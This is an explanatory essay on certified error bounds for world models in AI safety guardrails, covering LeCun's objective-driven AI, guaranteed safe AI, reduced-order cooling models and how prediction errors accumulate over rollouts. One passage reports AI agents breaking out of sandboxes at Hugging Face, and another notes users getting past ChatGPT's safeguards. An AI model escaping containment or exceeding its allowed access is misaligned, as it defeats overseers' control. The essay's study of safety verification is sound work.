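# Certified Error Bounds for General-Purpose World Models

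## What safety proposals ask of a world model

A world model predicts how the state of an environment changes when an agent acts. Engineers in control and robotics have worked with such models for decades, and psychologists have long supposed that people and animals have something similar in their heads. In machine learning, the term now usually means a neural network that learns to make these predictions from video, robot logs or text. Some researchers hope for a single general-purpose world model that predicts across many environments and tasks.

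Some AI safety proposals use a world model to predict the consequences of an action before the system takes it, so that the system can decline the action if the prediction looks bad. A rule or cost term that does this is called a guardrail. Because a guardrail checks the predicted outcome rather than the real one, its protection is only as good as the prediction is accurate. An error bound is a stated limit on how far the prediction can be from the real outcome, for given inputs and over a given length of time. Guaranteed safe AI and Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI are two families of proposals that depend heavily on accurate predictions.

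### States, actions and rollouts

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun defines a world model as a model that takes the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, and predicts the state at time t + 1.

One example is a wheeled robot that carries loads through a warehouse where people also work. The state is whatever the model tracks, such as the robot's position and speed and each worker's location. An action is a command for one step, such as a steering angle and a wheel speed for the next half second. After predicting the next state, the model can use that prediction and another action to predict the state after that. A prediction built up this way is a rollout, and the number of steps (or the length of time) it covers is the horizon. Twelve half-second steps make a six-second horizon.

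Cameras record pixels rather than the state itself, and in many current systems a network called an encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state. The rollout then runs entirely on these numbers. They have no labels showing which of them, if any, represents a worker's position, so a designer who wants to enforce a minimum distance needs another model to read the distance from the latent state. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) describes a parking system of this kind and points out that the reading contains errors from both the predicted latent states and the model that interprets them.

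### Objective-driven AI

LeCun set out his design in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, four of which do most of the work. Perception estimates the current state of the world. The world model predicts the states that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions. The cost module turns a state into a single number, which LeCun calls discomfort. The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. (The remaining two are a short-term memory and a configurator, which adjusts the other modules to the task.)

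The cost module consists of an intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire and training cannot alter, and a critic, a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost. Harm beyond the rollout horizon therefore enters the plan only through the critic's estimate, which is another learned prediction.

In his lecture slides LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, he separates a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, from a guardrail objective made of "immutable" terms. If ŝ_1 to ŝ_H are the predicted states over a horizon of H steps, the planner in its simplest form looks for the actions that minimise

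C_task(ŝ_H) + C_guard(ŝ_1) + C_guard(ŝ_2) + … + C_guard(ŝ_H).

The guardrail cost applies to every state along the way, so a route to the loading bay that runs over a worker's foot scores badly. LeCun notes that this procedure is the same as model predictive control, an established engineering method in which the system plans over the horizon, carries out the first action, observes, and plans again. For longer tasks, he would stack several world models, with the coarser ones planning further ahead.

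LeCun claims that this arrangement makes systems controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He is contrasting them with chatbots, whose developers try to train bad behaviour out of them. He put the claim more strongly in a July 2025 interview, which dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) transcribes: "by construction, they will have to abide by those guardrails".

This argument has some merit, because a user's prompt cannot rewrite a hard-wired cost term, whereas clever prompts have repeatedly got around a chatbot's training. However, a planner can trade a finite cost term against progress on the task, and Kim and colleagues observe that finite penalties do not guarantee that a plan respects its constraints. A designer can fix that by making the guardrail a hard limit. The more serious difficulty is that C_guard takes the predicted states as its input, so the architecture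 ensures "by construction" only that the *predicted* trajectory obeys the rule.

LeCun's slides include a latent variable, an extra input that represents whatever the model cannot know in advance. Varying it produces a range of plausible futures, and the planner can prepare for the worst of them. This helps, but the planner considers only futures that the trained model can produce. If no setting of the variable makes a worker start running, the plan will not account for that possibility.

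### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing alone cannot meet the standards regulators apply to aircraft and nuclear plants, because testers may fail to find the dangerous case. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got past its safeguards within a day of release. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety.

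Three components produce it. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks the system, or an individual output of the system, against the specification and issues a certificate that others can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues then lay down three criteria:

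1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification *with respect to the world model*. This may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an assurance that holds in the limit of more computation.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, conservatively overapproximates them.

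A model overapproximates when it includes more outcomes than can really occur, so that the real one is sure to be among them. Without the third criterion, the second could hold perfectly for a model that bears little resemblance to the warehouse. The third is also hard to meet, and how much it requires depends heavily on what counts as "feasible" in the phrase "where feasible".

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model with only enough detail to express the safety specification. Even so, their self-driving example requires formal models of the vehicle's other parts, the surrounding road users, the weather, and people, including their preferences and objectives. They expect some of these models to come from domain experts and others from data.

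They rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which state explicitly what influences what and with what probability. People can test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.
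- Level 3: human domain experts have fully audited the causal models, which machine learning may have helped to write.
- Level 4: the models carry formal proofs that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

LeCun's 2022 design appears on the paper's chart of this scale. It belongs at Level 1 as the levels are worded, since its world model is a network that learns its own representations from sensor data, and nobody can read the assumptions off its weights. A single system can also combine levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a machine's sensors far more rigorously than the people around it. They doubt that a model of those people can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

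### One wrong prediction in the warehouse

Suppose the robot's safety rule is to stay at least one metre from every person while it is moving. It needs to cross an aisle where a worker stands facing a shelf.

In LeCun's design, the perception module encodes the scene and the actor tries out many action sequences in the world model. The shortest route passes behind the worker. The model predicts that the worker will stay put and that the narrowest gap will be 1.4 metres. The guardrail cost is zero at every step, so the actor picks this route. Three seconds later the worker steps back to reach for a dropped scanner, and the real gap is 0.6 metres. Each module has worked as designed. Replanning after every step gives the robot a chance to brake if a new image arrives soon enough and the load is light enough to stop in time.

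In a guaranteed safe design, the engineers might write a model in which the worker may stand still or walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second, with no probabilities attached. The verifier has to prove that the robot will follow the one-metre rule for every one of these behaviours. It cannot prove this for the short route, so the robot waits or goes around. The model allows the step backwards that the learned predictor failed to handle, so the robot remains safe if the worker takes it. However, if a colleague shouts and the worker runs at four metres per second, the robot can still hit the worker. The proof for the longer route remains mathematically valid, but it assumes that the worker never moves faster than 1.5 metres per second.

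Both failures are model errors, because the prediction, or the set of predictions, left out what happened. On Kim and colleagues' tractor-trailer parking benchmark, the planner without its safety shield violated a constraint in 34.4% of trials and parked successfully in 60.4%. The shield widens each predicted path by a margin based on the model's errors on held-out trajectories, and adds a fallback that stops the vehicle. With the shield, violations fell to zero and successes rose to 82.3%. This suggests that an explicit allowance for error is useful, although the fallback also contributed to the improvement. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still over the horizon, which is not true of warehouse workers.

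A specification error can cause harm even when the world model predicts perfectly. If the load sticks out 1.2 metres from the robot's side and the rule measures distance from the chassis, the robot can still strike someone. Steven Byrnes raises a specification problem in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, arguing that nobody yet knows what to write in the intrinsic cost so that a capable agent would remain controllable or care about people. LeCun himself has called the design of objectives and guardrails "not a solved problem". An error bound on the world model would not answer Byrnes's criticism.

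### World models in 2026

Today's large world models come in roughly three kinds, and they predict quite different things.

Video generators predict complete future images. *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* (Bariach, 2026) considers a future in which such synthetic worlds shape the real one. LeCun thinks predicting complete images is a poor basis for planning, because most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over all possible frames.

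LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the latent state of the next observation and discards details that it cannot predict. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan for robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the same architecture to driving. Progress on planning has been slower than on perception. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes the ability of these models to support effective planning as still "limited" and reports improvements on simple control tasks.

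Language models can also act as simulators. Qwen-AgentWorld (2026) predicts how software environments respond to an agent's actions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails that rely on language models' predictions. In one setting, the predictor checked each eligible action and sent risky ones back for revision. On digital office workflows, this raised scores for following safety rules with all four models tested, for instance from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100 with GPT-5.6-Terra, at about six times the usual number of tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three.

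The predictions were part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues ran seven predictors on recorded trajectories and found that a predictor could be accurate overall while missing many of the risky cases, because most of the recorded actions were harmless. Performance on safety also dropped at longer horizons. However, guardrails sometimes still helped after the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so some of the benefit evidently came from making the agent pause and reconsider. The results are therefore an imperfect measure of model error.

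LeCun is now pursuing his design commercially. He told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a seed round of about $1 billion for his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. AMI Labs says it aims to build "controllable and safe" systems, with world models that let an agent plan "subject to safety guardrails". Its intended uses include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. LeCun, its executive chairman, is confident that engineering can deliver this. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls recent incidents, including the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, "totally preventable" and says the sandboxes meant to contain the agents were badly designed.

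He may be right about the sandboxes, but unlike a sandbox that holds, a guardrail on predicted outcomes depends on an accurate forecast of what the agent's actions will do. AMI Labs does not state in its public description how far its models' predictions may differ from what happens, or over what horizon.

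## What makes an error bound certified

A developer who wanted to state how far a model's predictions may differ from what happens would have to be quite specific. For a model that predicts air temperatures in a data centre, the statement might read:

*For any heat load from 20 to 60 kilowatts and any air-conditioner setting from 15 to 25 °C, the air entering each server rack will stay within 1 °C of the predicted temperature for the next 30 seconds, provided that every fan works and nobody moves a rack.*

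This invented example has the five parts that any error bound needs:

- The quantity bounded is the temperature of the air entering each rack. Humidity could be far from the prediction without breaking the bound.
- The distance is the largest difference, in degrees, at any rack.
- The inputs covered are the heat loads and settings within the two ranges.
- The horizon is 30 seconds.
- The assumptions are that the fans work and the racks stay put. The conditions under which they hold make up the bound's validity domain.

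The choice of distance matters because a small average error can hide large local ones. In *Reduced order thermal modeling of data centers via distributed sensor data*, Samadiani, Joshi and colleagues predicted temperatures throughout a working data centre. Their average error was 0.68 °C (3.2%), but their largest local error was about 8 °C (nearly 40% on the same scale). A 1 °C bound on the average error would have been true, but a server where the local error was large could still have overheated.

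Some models predict probabilities instead of a single value, so their error is measured as a distance between the predicted and true distributions. A common choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most 0.01, the predicted chance of any event, such as a rack overheating, is off by at most one percentage point.

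An error bound also depends on the inputs it covers. In *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025), a model reconstructed the temperatures across a test room from 12 sensors on its boundaries. The error averaged 0.6% and stayed below 1 °C, which the paper attributes to the test cases lying inside the range of settings in the training data. The result doesn't show how large the error would be outside that range.

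### Four things that people call guarantees

An a priori bound is one that somebody proves before anyone uses the prediction. Willcox (2018), in *Model Order Reduction*, gives the example of balanced truncation, a way of simplifying linear time-invariant systems. In such a system, doubling the input doubles the response, and the rules stay the same over time. The method scores each of the system's n internal states by how strongly inputs drive it and how strongly it affects the output. Engineers keep the r states with the highest scores and drop the rest. If the system is stable and starts from rest, the true output y and the simplified output ŷ satisfy

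‖y − ŷ‖ ≤ 2(σ_{r+1} + … + σ_n) ‖u‖,

where u is the input, the σ's are the scores of the dropped states, and ‖·‖ measures the size of a signal over all time. Engineers can calculate the multiplier of ‖u‖ before they run the model. The bound covers every input of finite size and has no limited horizon, which is a remarkably strong result, but it depends on linearity.

An a posteriori bound comes from checking a prediction after the model has made it. Suppose the true state x solves a known equation Ax = b, and a fast model produces the approximation x̂. Substituting x̂ into the equation leaves a residual, r = b − Ax̂, which is zero only if x̂ is exactly right. The error then satisfies

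‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / σ_min(A),

where σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A, a measure of how well the equation pins down its solution. With a residual of 0.02 and σ_min of 0.1, the error is at most 0.2. With σ_min of 0.001, the same residual allows an error of 20. Brunini, Parish and colleagues, in *Projection-Based Model Reduction for Coupled Conduction—Enclosure Radiation Systems*, use the residual at each time step as an error indicator for a fast heat-transfer model. An indicator without the σ_min part can flag a suspicious prediction, but it does not limit the error. The method also needs a governing equation, and nobody has one for a warehouse worker.

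A statistical coverage statement bounds how often predictions miss. Conformal prediction, for example, puts a range around each prediction that contains the real outcome in 95% of cases. The proof assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. Even then, the dangerous cases could be concentrated in the other 5%.

A confidence score proves nothing about error. One popular score is the agreement among separately trained networks. Disagreement is a useful warning, but networks that have all learned the same mistake will agree on it. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, calls such scores "a diagnostic, not a certificate".

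A priori bounds, a posteriori bounds and coverage statements can all be certified, because each can be proved from written assumptions. Good test results alone do not certify a bound. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025) reports a neural network that predicts a large data centre's temperatures in about 0.01 seconds, with a median error of 0.18 °C and most errors within 2.5 °C. An operator might reasonably find that network more useful than a certified model with a 3 °C bound, but these results do not limit how large the remaining errors can be.

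### Why every proof is about a model

An argument from a proof to a real data centre has three steps:

1. In every system that satisfies the assumptions, the prediction error is at most 1 °C.
2. This data centre will satisfy the assumptions for the next 30 seconds.
3. Therefore the prediction error here will be at most 1 °C.

A computer can check the proof of step 1. Step 2 is a claim about fans and racks, supported by inspections, sensors and past experience. If there is a 1% chance that step 2 is false, then the proof leaves up to a 1% chance of an unbounded error, and tightening the mathematics in step 1 does not reduce that chance.

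Critics of guaranteed safe AI often make this point. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the example of NASA's Perseverance lander. Engineers proved properties of its onboard software, but Dickson notes that no proof covered the physical landing or the possibility of a short circuit or a defective transistor.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, quotes this passage and accepts that the guarantees concern a model. It replies, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a formal world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right to us. Once the assumption "every fan works" is written down, an engineer can check it with a sensor and have a runtime monitor switch to a fallback when a fan stops. However, a written assumption can still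 be false, and the reply is weaker for assumptions that nobody thought to write down.

### Accurate, exact and vacuous predictions

The same defence includes the example of a world model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50. If the temperature is 31, the prediction is accurate, though far from exact. A prediction of 33.47 would have been more exact but wrong. If the equipment tolerates 60, a verifier only needs to know that the temperature will stay below 50.

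In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, a model is sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. Safety proofs need soundness but often don't need completeness.

This is why Dalrymple and colleagues ask for overapproximation. Let F(s, a) be the set of next states that a model allows when the system takes action a in state s. The model is a sound overapproximation if the real next state always belongs to F(s, a). If the real state starts in the predicted set, it therefore stays in the predicted set at every step of the rollout. For the warehouse worker, with a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second, the predicted set after two seconds is a disc of radius 3 metres. The worker is somewhere in the disc if the limit holds, but most of the disc covers places the worker will not go.

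Listing the worker's possible movements without probabilities is called nondeterminism. Assuming instead that every direction is equally likely could let a verifier accept a risky route because a step towards the robot is improbable. Under nondeterminism, the route must be safe for every listed movement. One model can combine probabilities with nondeterminism, for instance by taking the failure rate of the robot's brakes from test records while leaving the worker's movements without probabilities.

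The easiest way to make a model sound is to let F(s, a) contain every possible state. Such a model is never wrong, but it is useless because its predictions include a parked robot lurching forward, so the verifier cannot approve any action, even doing nothing. Such a bound is vacuous. Another example is a bound of 1 on total variation distance, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

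Less extreme bounds may be vacuous for one purpose and useful for another. A bound of "below 50" is enough for equipment that tolerates 60 but useless if the servers must stay below 27. Widening the predicted set makes soundness easier to achieve but leaves the system fewer actions it can take, and people disagree about whether a set can be both wide enough to be sound and narrow enough to be useful in complicated environments.

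Models can also be useful without being sound. The defence of guaranteed safe AI describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind whose developers approximated the contact between soft rubber and ball with three extra springs. The approximation had no certified error bound, but it was good enough for the robot to win many games. However, losing a point because of a bad prediction does much less harm than overheating a data hall.

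### A cooling model that came with a certificate

Ghosh, an independent researcher, argues that by the early 2010s engineers had built world models with certificates, called reduced-order models. Simulating the airflow in a building from the laws of physics can take hours or days, which is too slow for choosing the next air-conditioner setting. A reduced-order model compresses the problem into a few numbers.

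Ghosh's main example, a data-centre cooling system, comes from Ghosh's own work with Yogendra Joshi, so the account is not independent. About a hundred sensors recorded air temperatures under various conditions. Proper orthogonal decomposition then found temperature patterns, called modes, whose weighted sums closely reproduced the recordings. Ten or fewer weights were enough to summarise the hundred readings.

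These weights played the role of the latent state in a modern world model. The system predicted how they would change for a given heat load and cooling setting, then added the patterns back together to get the temperatures everywhere, including between sensors. A program searched for a good setting, applied it and checked the result. Ghosh reports that this cut cooling energy by tens of percent. Ghosh's 2013 dissertation, *Transient reduced-order convective heat transfer modeling for a data center*, also describes using the method to work out how quickly operators must respond to a power outage.

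A simplified calculation shows where a bound on such a model comes from. Decomposition gives each mode a singular value σ_i. If engineers keep r modes, the squared errors in reproducing all the recordings add up to exactly σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + …, so they know the compression error before making any predictions. The largest error on a single recording is denoted ε.

New conditions add a second source of error. Suppose there are recordings at two heat loads, a distance h apart, and the model draws a straight line between them to predict the temperatures at a load in between. If M limits how sharply temperature can curve as the load changes (formally, the size of its second derivative), then the total error is at most

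ε + Mh²/8.

For a load h/2 outside the recorded range, the same reasoning gives a bound of 2ε + 3Mh²/8. If ε is 0.2 °C and Mh²/8 is 0.3 °C, the bound is 0.5 °C inside the range and 1.3 °C at that load. The model can therefore report a wider margin as soon as it receives an unfamiliar heat load, before the prediction fails. The value of M has to come from physics or experiments, and if it is too low, the bound is false.

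Sparse sensors add further error, because two patterns that differ in the middle of a room may produce almost the same sensor readings. For this reason, *Improving performance estimation of a PCM-integrated solar chimney* (2025) computes a separate a priori bound for each combination of modes and sensors. In *A fast food-freezing temperature estimation framework using optimally located sensors* (2024), the theoretical bound agreed with the average measured error, which peaked at 5% as freezing began and then stayed below 1%. This suggests that the bound is far from vacuous, but agreement with an average is weak evidence that a bound holds in the worst case.

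For the cooling system, Ghosh gives a certified error of a few percent within the tested range and about ten percent outside it, with larger errors at some locations. Outside the range, operators were to trust predictions for only some tens of seconds. The manuscript attributes the results to two papers with Joshi, one on error estimation, but marks both references as unverified.

The early papers partly support these numbers. Ghosh and Joshi (2014), in *Proper Orthogonal Decomposition-Based Modeling Framework for Improving Spatial Resolution*, predicted temperatures at new locations behind a test rack after a sudden change in its heat load, with a largest error of 3.2% and a root mean square error (a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors) of 1.9%. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced-order modeling framework for improving spatial resolution*, found a root mean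 square error of about 5% for three racks in a real facility. Both papers compared predictions with measurements, which gives evidence of accuracy but does not certify an error bound. We rely on Ghosh's 2026 account for the ten percent, the tens of seconds and the word "certified".

The most basic limitation Ghosh acknowledges is linearity. A fixed set of patterns works well when temperatures rise and fall in the same places. It works badly for a sharp front of hot air moving across a room, because each position of the front needs its own pattern. Even with the best set of n patterns, the error then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many patterns. Carlberg's *Breaking computational barriers* describes a priori bounds as mature for linear systems and some well-behaved physical equations, but describes the standard reduced models of nonlinear dynamics as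 inaccurate and often unstable. Duke University's *Extrapolative Potential of Turbulent ROMs* notes that, for turbulent flows, engineers cannot tell how well a set of patterns captures the dynamics until they test the model.

The cooling model was also specific to one facility with one method of delivering air. Engineers had measured the constants in its dynamics on site, so a second data centre would have needed its own experiments. Finally, the horizon was only tens of seconds, which is enough for adjusting an air conditioner but not for planning a day's operations. Short horizons are a common problem. *Error Estimation for Reduced-Order Models* describes a method that replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation around the starting moment, and its estimates hold for only a few time steps.

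### Ghosh's acceptance test

Ghosh proposes a test for any model that controls a system where mistakes have severe consequences. For every action under consideration, the model must either predict the outcome within a certified tolerance or signal that it cannot. A model fails if it gives confident predictions outside the region where it is valid. A fairly inaccurate model that reliably signals when it cannot predict can therefore pass where a more accurate model without such a signal fails.

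We think this is a sensible minimum, with two reservations. A model that refused every query by answering "anything can happen" would pass the test, so the test needs a companion measure of how often the model gives a usable answer. (Ghosh asks elsewhere for refusals that are informative rather than vacuous.) Refusing also has to be safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a data hall keeps heating up if its controller doesn't choose a setting.

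To refuse reliably, a system needs some way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Ghosh points to a 1991 face-recognition system by Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland, which rebuilt each image from a small set of face patterns and rejected it as not a face if the result was too far from the original. This test was sensible and took little computation, but the distance it measured did not put a limit on the chance of misidentifying a real face.

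Ghosh's definition covers models of one specific physical system and explicitly excludes general planners such as LeCun's. In a data hall, for example, engineers know which temperatures matter, can list the heat loads to expect, and have equations for heat and air. A general-purpose model has to handle people, software and machinery that its developers have never seen. It has no agreed list of inputs and, for much of what it predicts, no equation for calculating a residual. If the model predicts latent states, a bound must also cover the errors of any component that interprets them.

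According to Ghosh, neural networks that predict dynamics do not yet have an accepted method of certification like the one linear reduced-order models had. The closest result Ghosh discusses is a 2026 theorem about LeJEPA, a training method from LeCun's family of architectures. It shows that LeJEPA recovers the world's true underlying variables, up to a linear transformation, if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution and change according to a fixed rule plus random noise. The theorem describes what the network learns in training and does not bound the error of any particular prediction.

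Ghosh suggests training one model on many facilities and adapting it to each new site with a few days of data, but it is an open question whether a certificate could still hold after the adaptation. A more near-term option is to have a large learned model propose actions and a small verified model that can veto them. The certificate then covers only what the small model covers, so a general-purpose system would need a verified model for each environment it enters and a reliable way to tell which environment it is in.

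## How prediction errors accumulate and when they change a decision

A guardrail checks a whole plan, and predicting a plan's outcome takes many one-step predictions. Besides a bound on the error of a single step, a designer therefore needs to know how far a rollout can drift from the real outcome after H steps, and whether that drift is large enough to make the system choose a worse action.

### From one step to H steps

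Suppose that when the warehouse robot sounds its horn, the worker stands still with probability 0.90, steps back with probability 0.07 and walks away with probability 0.03. The model predicts 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. The total variation distance is 0.02, which is the largest gap between the predicted and real probabilities of any event, including combined events such as "the worker moves". The two distributions share the other 98% of their probability, so we can imagine running the model and the real world side by side, with random draws matched so that they agree 98% of the time.

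Now suppose that the distance is at most ε for every state and action. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, give a short proof of what follows over many steps. Let D_h be the distance between the predicted and real distributions over states after h steps. Two comparisons limit how much it can grow in one step:

- Starting from the same distribution, one step of the model and one step of the real world lead to results at most ε apart.
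- Starting from two distributions that are D_{h−1} apart, one step of the real world cannot push them further apart, because it treats equal states equally.

Together these give D_h ≤ ε + D_{h−1}. The model and the real world start from the same state, so D_0 = 0 and

D_H ≤ Hε.

A safety rule usually applies to the whole path. For example, the robot must not come too close to the worker at any step. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove the corresponding result for paths by comparing the two runs side by side. The runs match until their first disagreement, and each step adds at most ε to the chance that a disagreement has happened. With ε = 0.01 and the robot's 12-step horizon, the predicted chance of a violation could be wrong by up to 12 percentage points, so a predicted 1% could be as high as 13%.

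The bound Hε becomes vacuous once it reaches 1, which takes 100 steps at ε = 0.01. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) avoids this by tracking the overlap between the two distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap, so the distance after H steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. At ε = 0.01, that is 11.4% after 12 steps and 63% after 100.

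The condition on ε is hard to meet because it must hold in every state the rollout could reach, and a small average error on test data does not guarantee that.

### Accumulated reward and the simulation lemma

Planners often compare total reward or total cost over the horizon, and errors in a total grow faster. The simulation lemma bounds these errors. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on how a learning agent should explore.

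Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's reward predictions are off by at most ε_r. The first reward depends on the starting state, which the model knows. The reward after t transitions depends on a distribution that may be off by tε, so its expected value may be off by up to tε. Adding these up over H steps gives

|J − Ĵ| ≤ Hε_r + ε(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = Hε_r + εH(H − 1)/2,

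where J is the real expected total and Ĵ the predicted one. Doubling the horizon doubles the part that comes from reward errors and roughly quadruples the part that comes from transition errors. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly treats transition errors as the more serious of the two.

With ε = 0.01 and perfect reward predictions, the predicted total may be off by up to 0.66 out of a possible 12 over 12 steps, and by up to 49.5 out of a possible 100 over 100 steps. The largest possible total also grows with the horizon H, so the error as a share of that total grows only linearly with H.

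Prediction error can grow quadratically with the horizon H. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the real system earns the full reward at every step after the first, but the model wrongly includes a chance ε, at each step, of entering a state that earns nothing and has no exit. Entering that state early removes all later rewards from the prediction, so the total error grows at this rate while Hε is small.

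The usual formula is too pessimistic over longer horizons. At ε = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, it allows an error of 4,995 in a total that cannot exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr's version allows 900, which is below the maximum but still useless for most purposes. They also construct a pair of systems whose error equals their bound, so no proof could give a tighter bound using ε alone. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how developers train the model. Developers can also reduce H by predicting in fewer, longer steps, provided that the error per step does not rise to match.

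### The chance of staying safe for n steps

Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation in a footnote to show how a guarantee can account for doubts about the world model. Suppose a verifier has proved that a plan is safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

If the robot takes a step every half second, 1,000 steps last a little over eight minutes and an eight-hour shift has 57,600 steps. The formula gives these minimum probabilities of safety:

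| Error per step (ε) | 12 steps | 1,000 steps | 57,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.8% | 37% | about 0% |
| 0.00001 | 99.99% | 99% | 56% |
| 0.0000001 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.4% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step supports only 37% assurance over eight minutes. Raising that to 99% requires a per-step error rate ε near 0.00001, and 99% assurance over the shift requires about 0.00000017.

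These are minimum probabilities. The real ones may be much higher, because the formula counts every model error as a violation, although most errors would do no harm. For example, the worker might scratch an ear when the model predicted only standing still. The errors do not have to be independent, but the chance of a new one must stay below ε whatever has happened before.

A robot that replans every half second starts each rollout from a fresh measurement, so drift from earlier rollouts does not carry over. However, something outside the model's predictions can still happen at any of the 57,600 steps in an eight-hour shift. Short rollouts therefore help with safety over a whole shift only if the robot can also respond safely to surprises, for instance by stopping.

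### Errors measured as distances

Total variation distance is a poor measure of error for a model that predicts a single value. If the model predicts a gap of 1.40 metres and the real gap is 1.41 metres, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the two values differ, however slightly. It is more useful to report the error as one centimetre.

Prediction errors can grow during a rollout because each prediction starts from a slightly wrong state. If one step can multiply a small gap between two states by at most a fixed factor, called a Lipschitz constant, we can prove a bound on the final error. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) does this for systems where that factor is small enough.

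In chaotic systems, small gaps keep growing. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, describe the growth of a weather forecast's error roughly as

error after time t ≈ δe^{λt},

where δ is the error in the starting state and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. If a decision can tolerate an error of Δ, setting the right-hand side equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the useful horizon:

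T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Forecast errors in the atmosphere roughly double each day, so the growth rate λ is about 0.69 per day. If the tolerance is 1,000 times the starting error, the forecast horizon is about 10 days. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurements adds about 3.3 days, however precise they already were. Extending the horizon from 10 days to 20 would take measurements about 1,000 times more precise.

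HealDA, a neural network that estimates the current state of the atmosphere from satellite and other observations, provides a rough check on this formula. Gupta and colleagues judge its errors to be about twice those of the standard reference data. If errors double once a day, starting with twice the error should shorten a forecast's useful range by about a day. Their forecasts from HealDA's estimates lost a little under a day. They also note that gaining one day of range takes about a decade of development with traditional methods.

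An imperfect model adds its own error, which Gupta and colleagues represent as faster growth. If this error shortened the doubling time from 24 hours to 20, the 10-day horizon would fall to 8.3 days. These estimates are not certified bounds, because the growth rate is a typical value and a proof would need the fastest rate that could occur in any weather. The exponential also describes only small errors, since a forecast can hardly get worse than a random guess for the season.

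The limit on weather forecasting is usually estimated at about two weeks, but it is somewhat unclear how firm that limit is. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes adjusting the starting state of a machine-learning weather model until its forecasts matched what later happened, which produced skilful predictions out to at least 33 days. Forecasters can't use this method in practice because it requires knowing the later weather.

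Adjusting a forecast's starting state may also compensate for flaws in the model instead of correcting errors in the starting state. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that starting states adjusted using GraphCast cut that model's ten-day error by an average of 86%. In a second model, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement from the same states peaked at 21%, so some of the adjustment was evidently making up for GraphCast's own flaws. When Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, the forecasts improved by a similar amount.

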